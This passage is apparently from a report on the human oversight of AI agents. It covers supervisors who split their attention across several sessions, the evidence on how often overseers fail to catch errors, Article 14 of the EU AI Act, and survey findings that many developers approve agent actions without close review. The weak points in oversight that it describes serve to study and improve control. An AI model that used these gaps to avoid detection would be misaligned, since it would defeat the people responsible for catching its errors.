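One person may also supervise several agents. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed. With four sessions, he can watch each for at most a quarter of the time. He still reviews each item himself when the work affects other teams. This is a sensible way to divide his attention if he can tell in advance where errors would matter.

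Many organizations nevertheless rely on people to catch the errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and others of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation. Yet none of the experiments above followed the same supervisors for months while inserting known errors, so they can't show how *q*, the chance that the human fails to prevent harm, changes with experience. They also didn't measure how *q* changes as one person takes on more agents. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where people can run the code to see whether it works. It may apply poorly to agents that handle contracts or insurance claims.

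### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union has written human oversight into law. Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
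- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as border control. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

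These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which generally include an agent that screens job applicants but not normally an ordinary coding assistant. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

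Naming automation bias in the law is useful, but awareness may not change behavior. In the developer survey, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This result gives little reason to expect a warning in a manual to help much, although knowing about incidents differs from knowing one's own tendency to defer.

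Anthropic argues against rules that require people to approve every action, because such rules add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits if its agents need fewer approvals, but its experiment with dangerous commands supports the argument. Article 14 does not require approval of every action. It also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a provider could give people a stop button and a warning about automation bias without checking whether they notice errors. Planting known errors would show whether they do, as long as the test is repeated after people have used the system for months.
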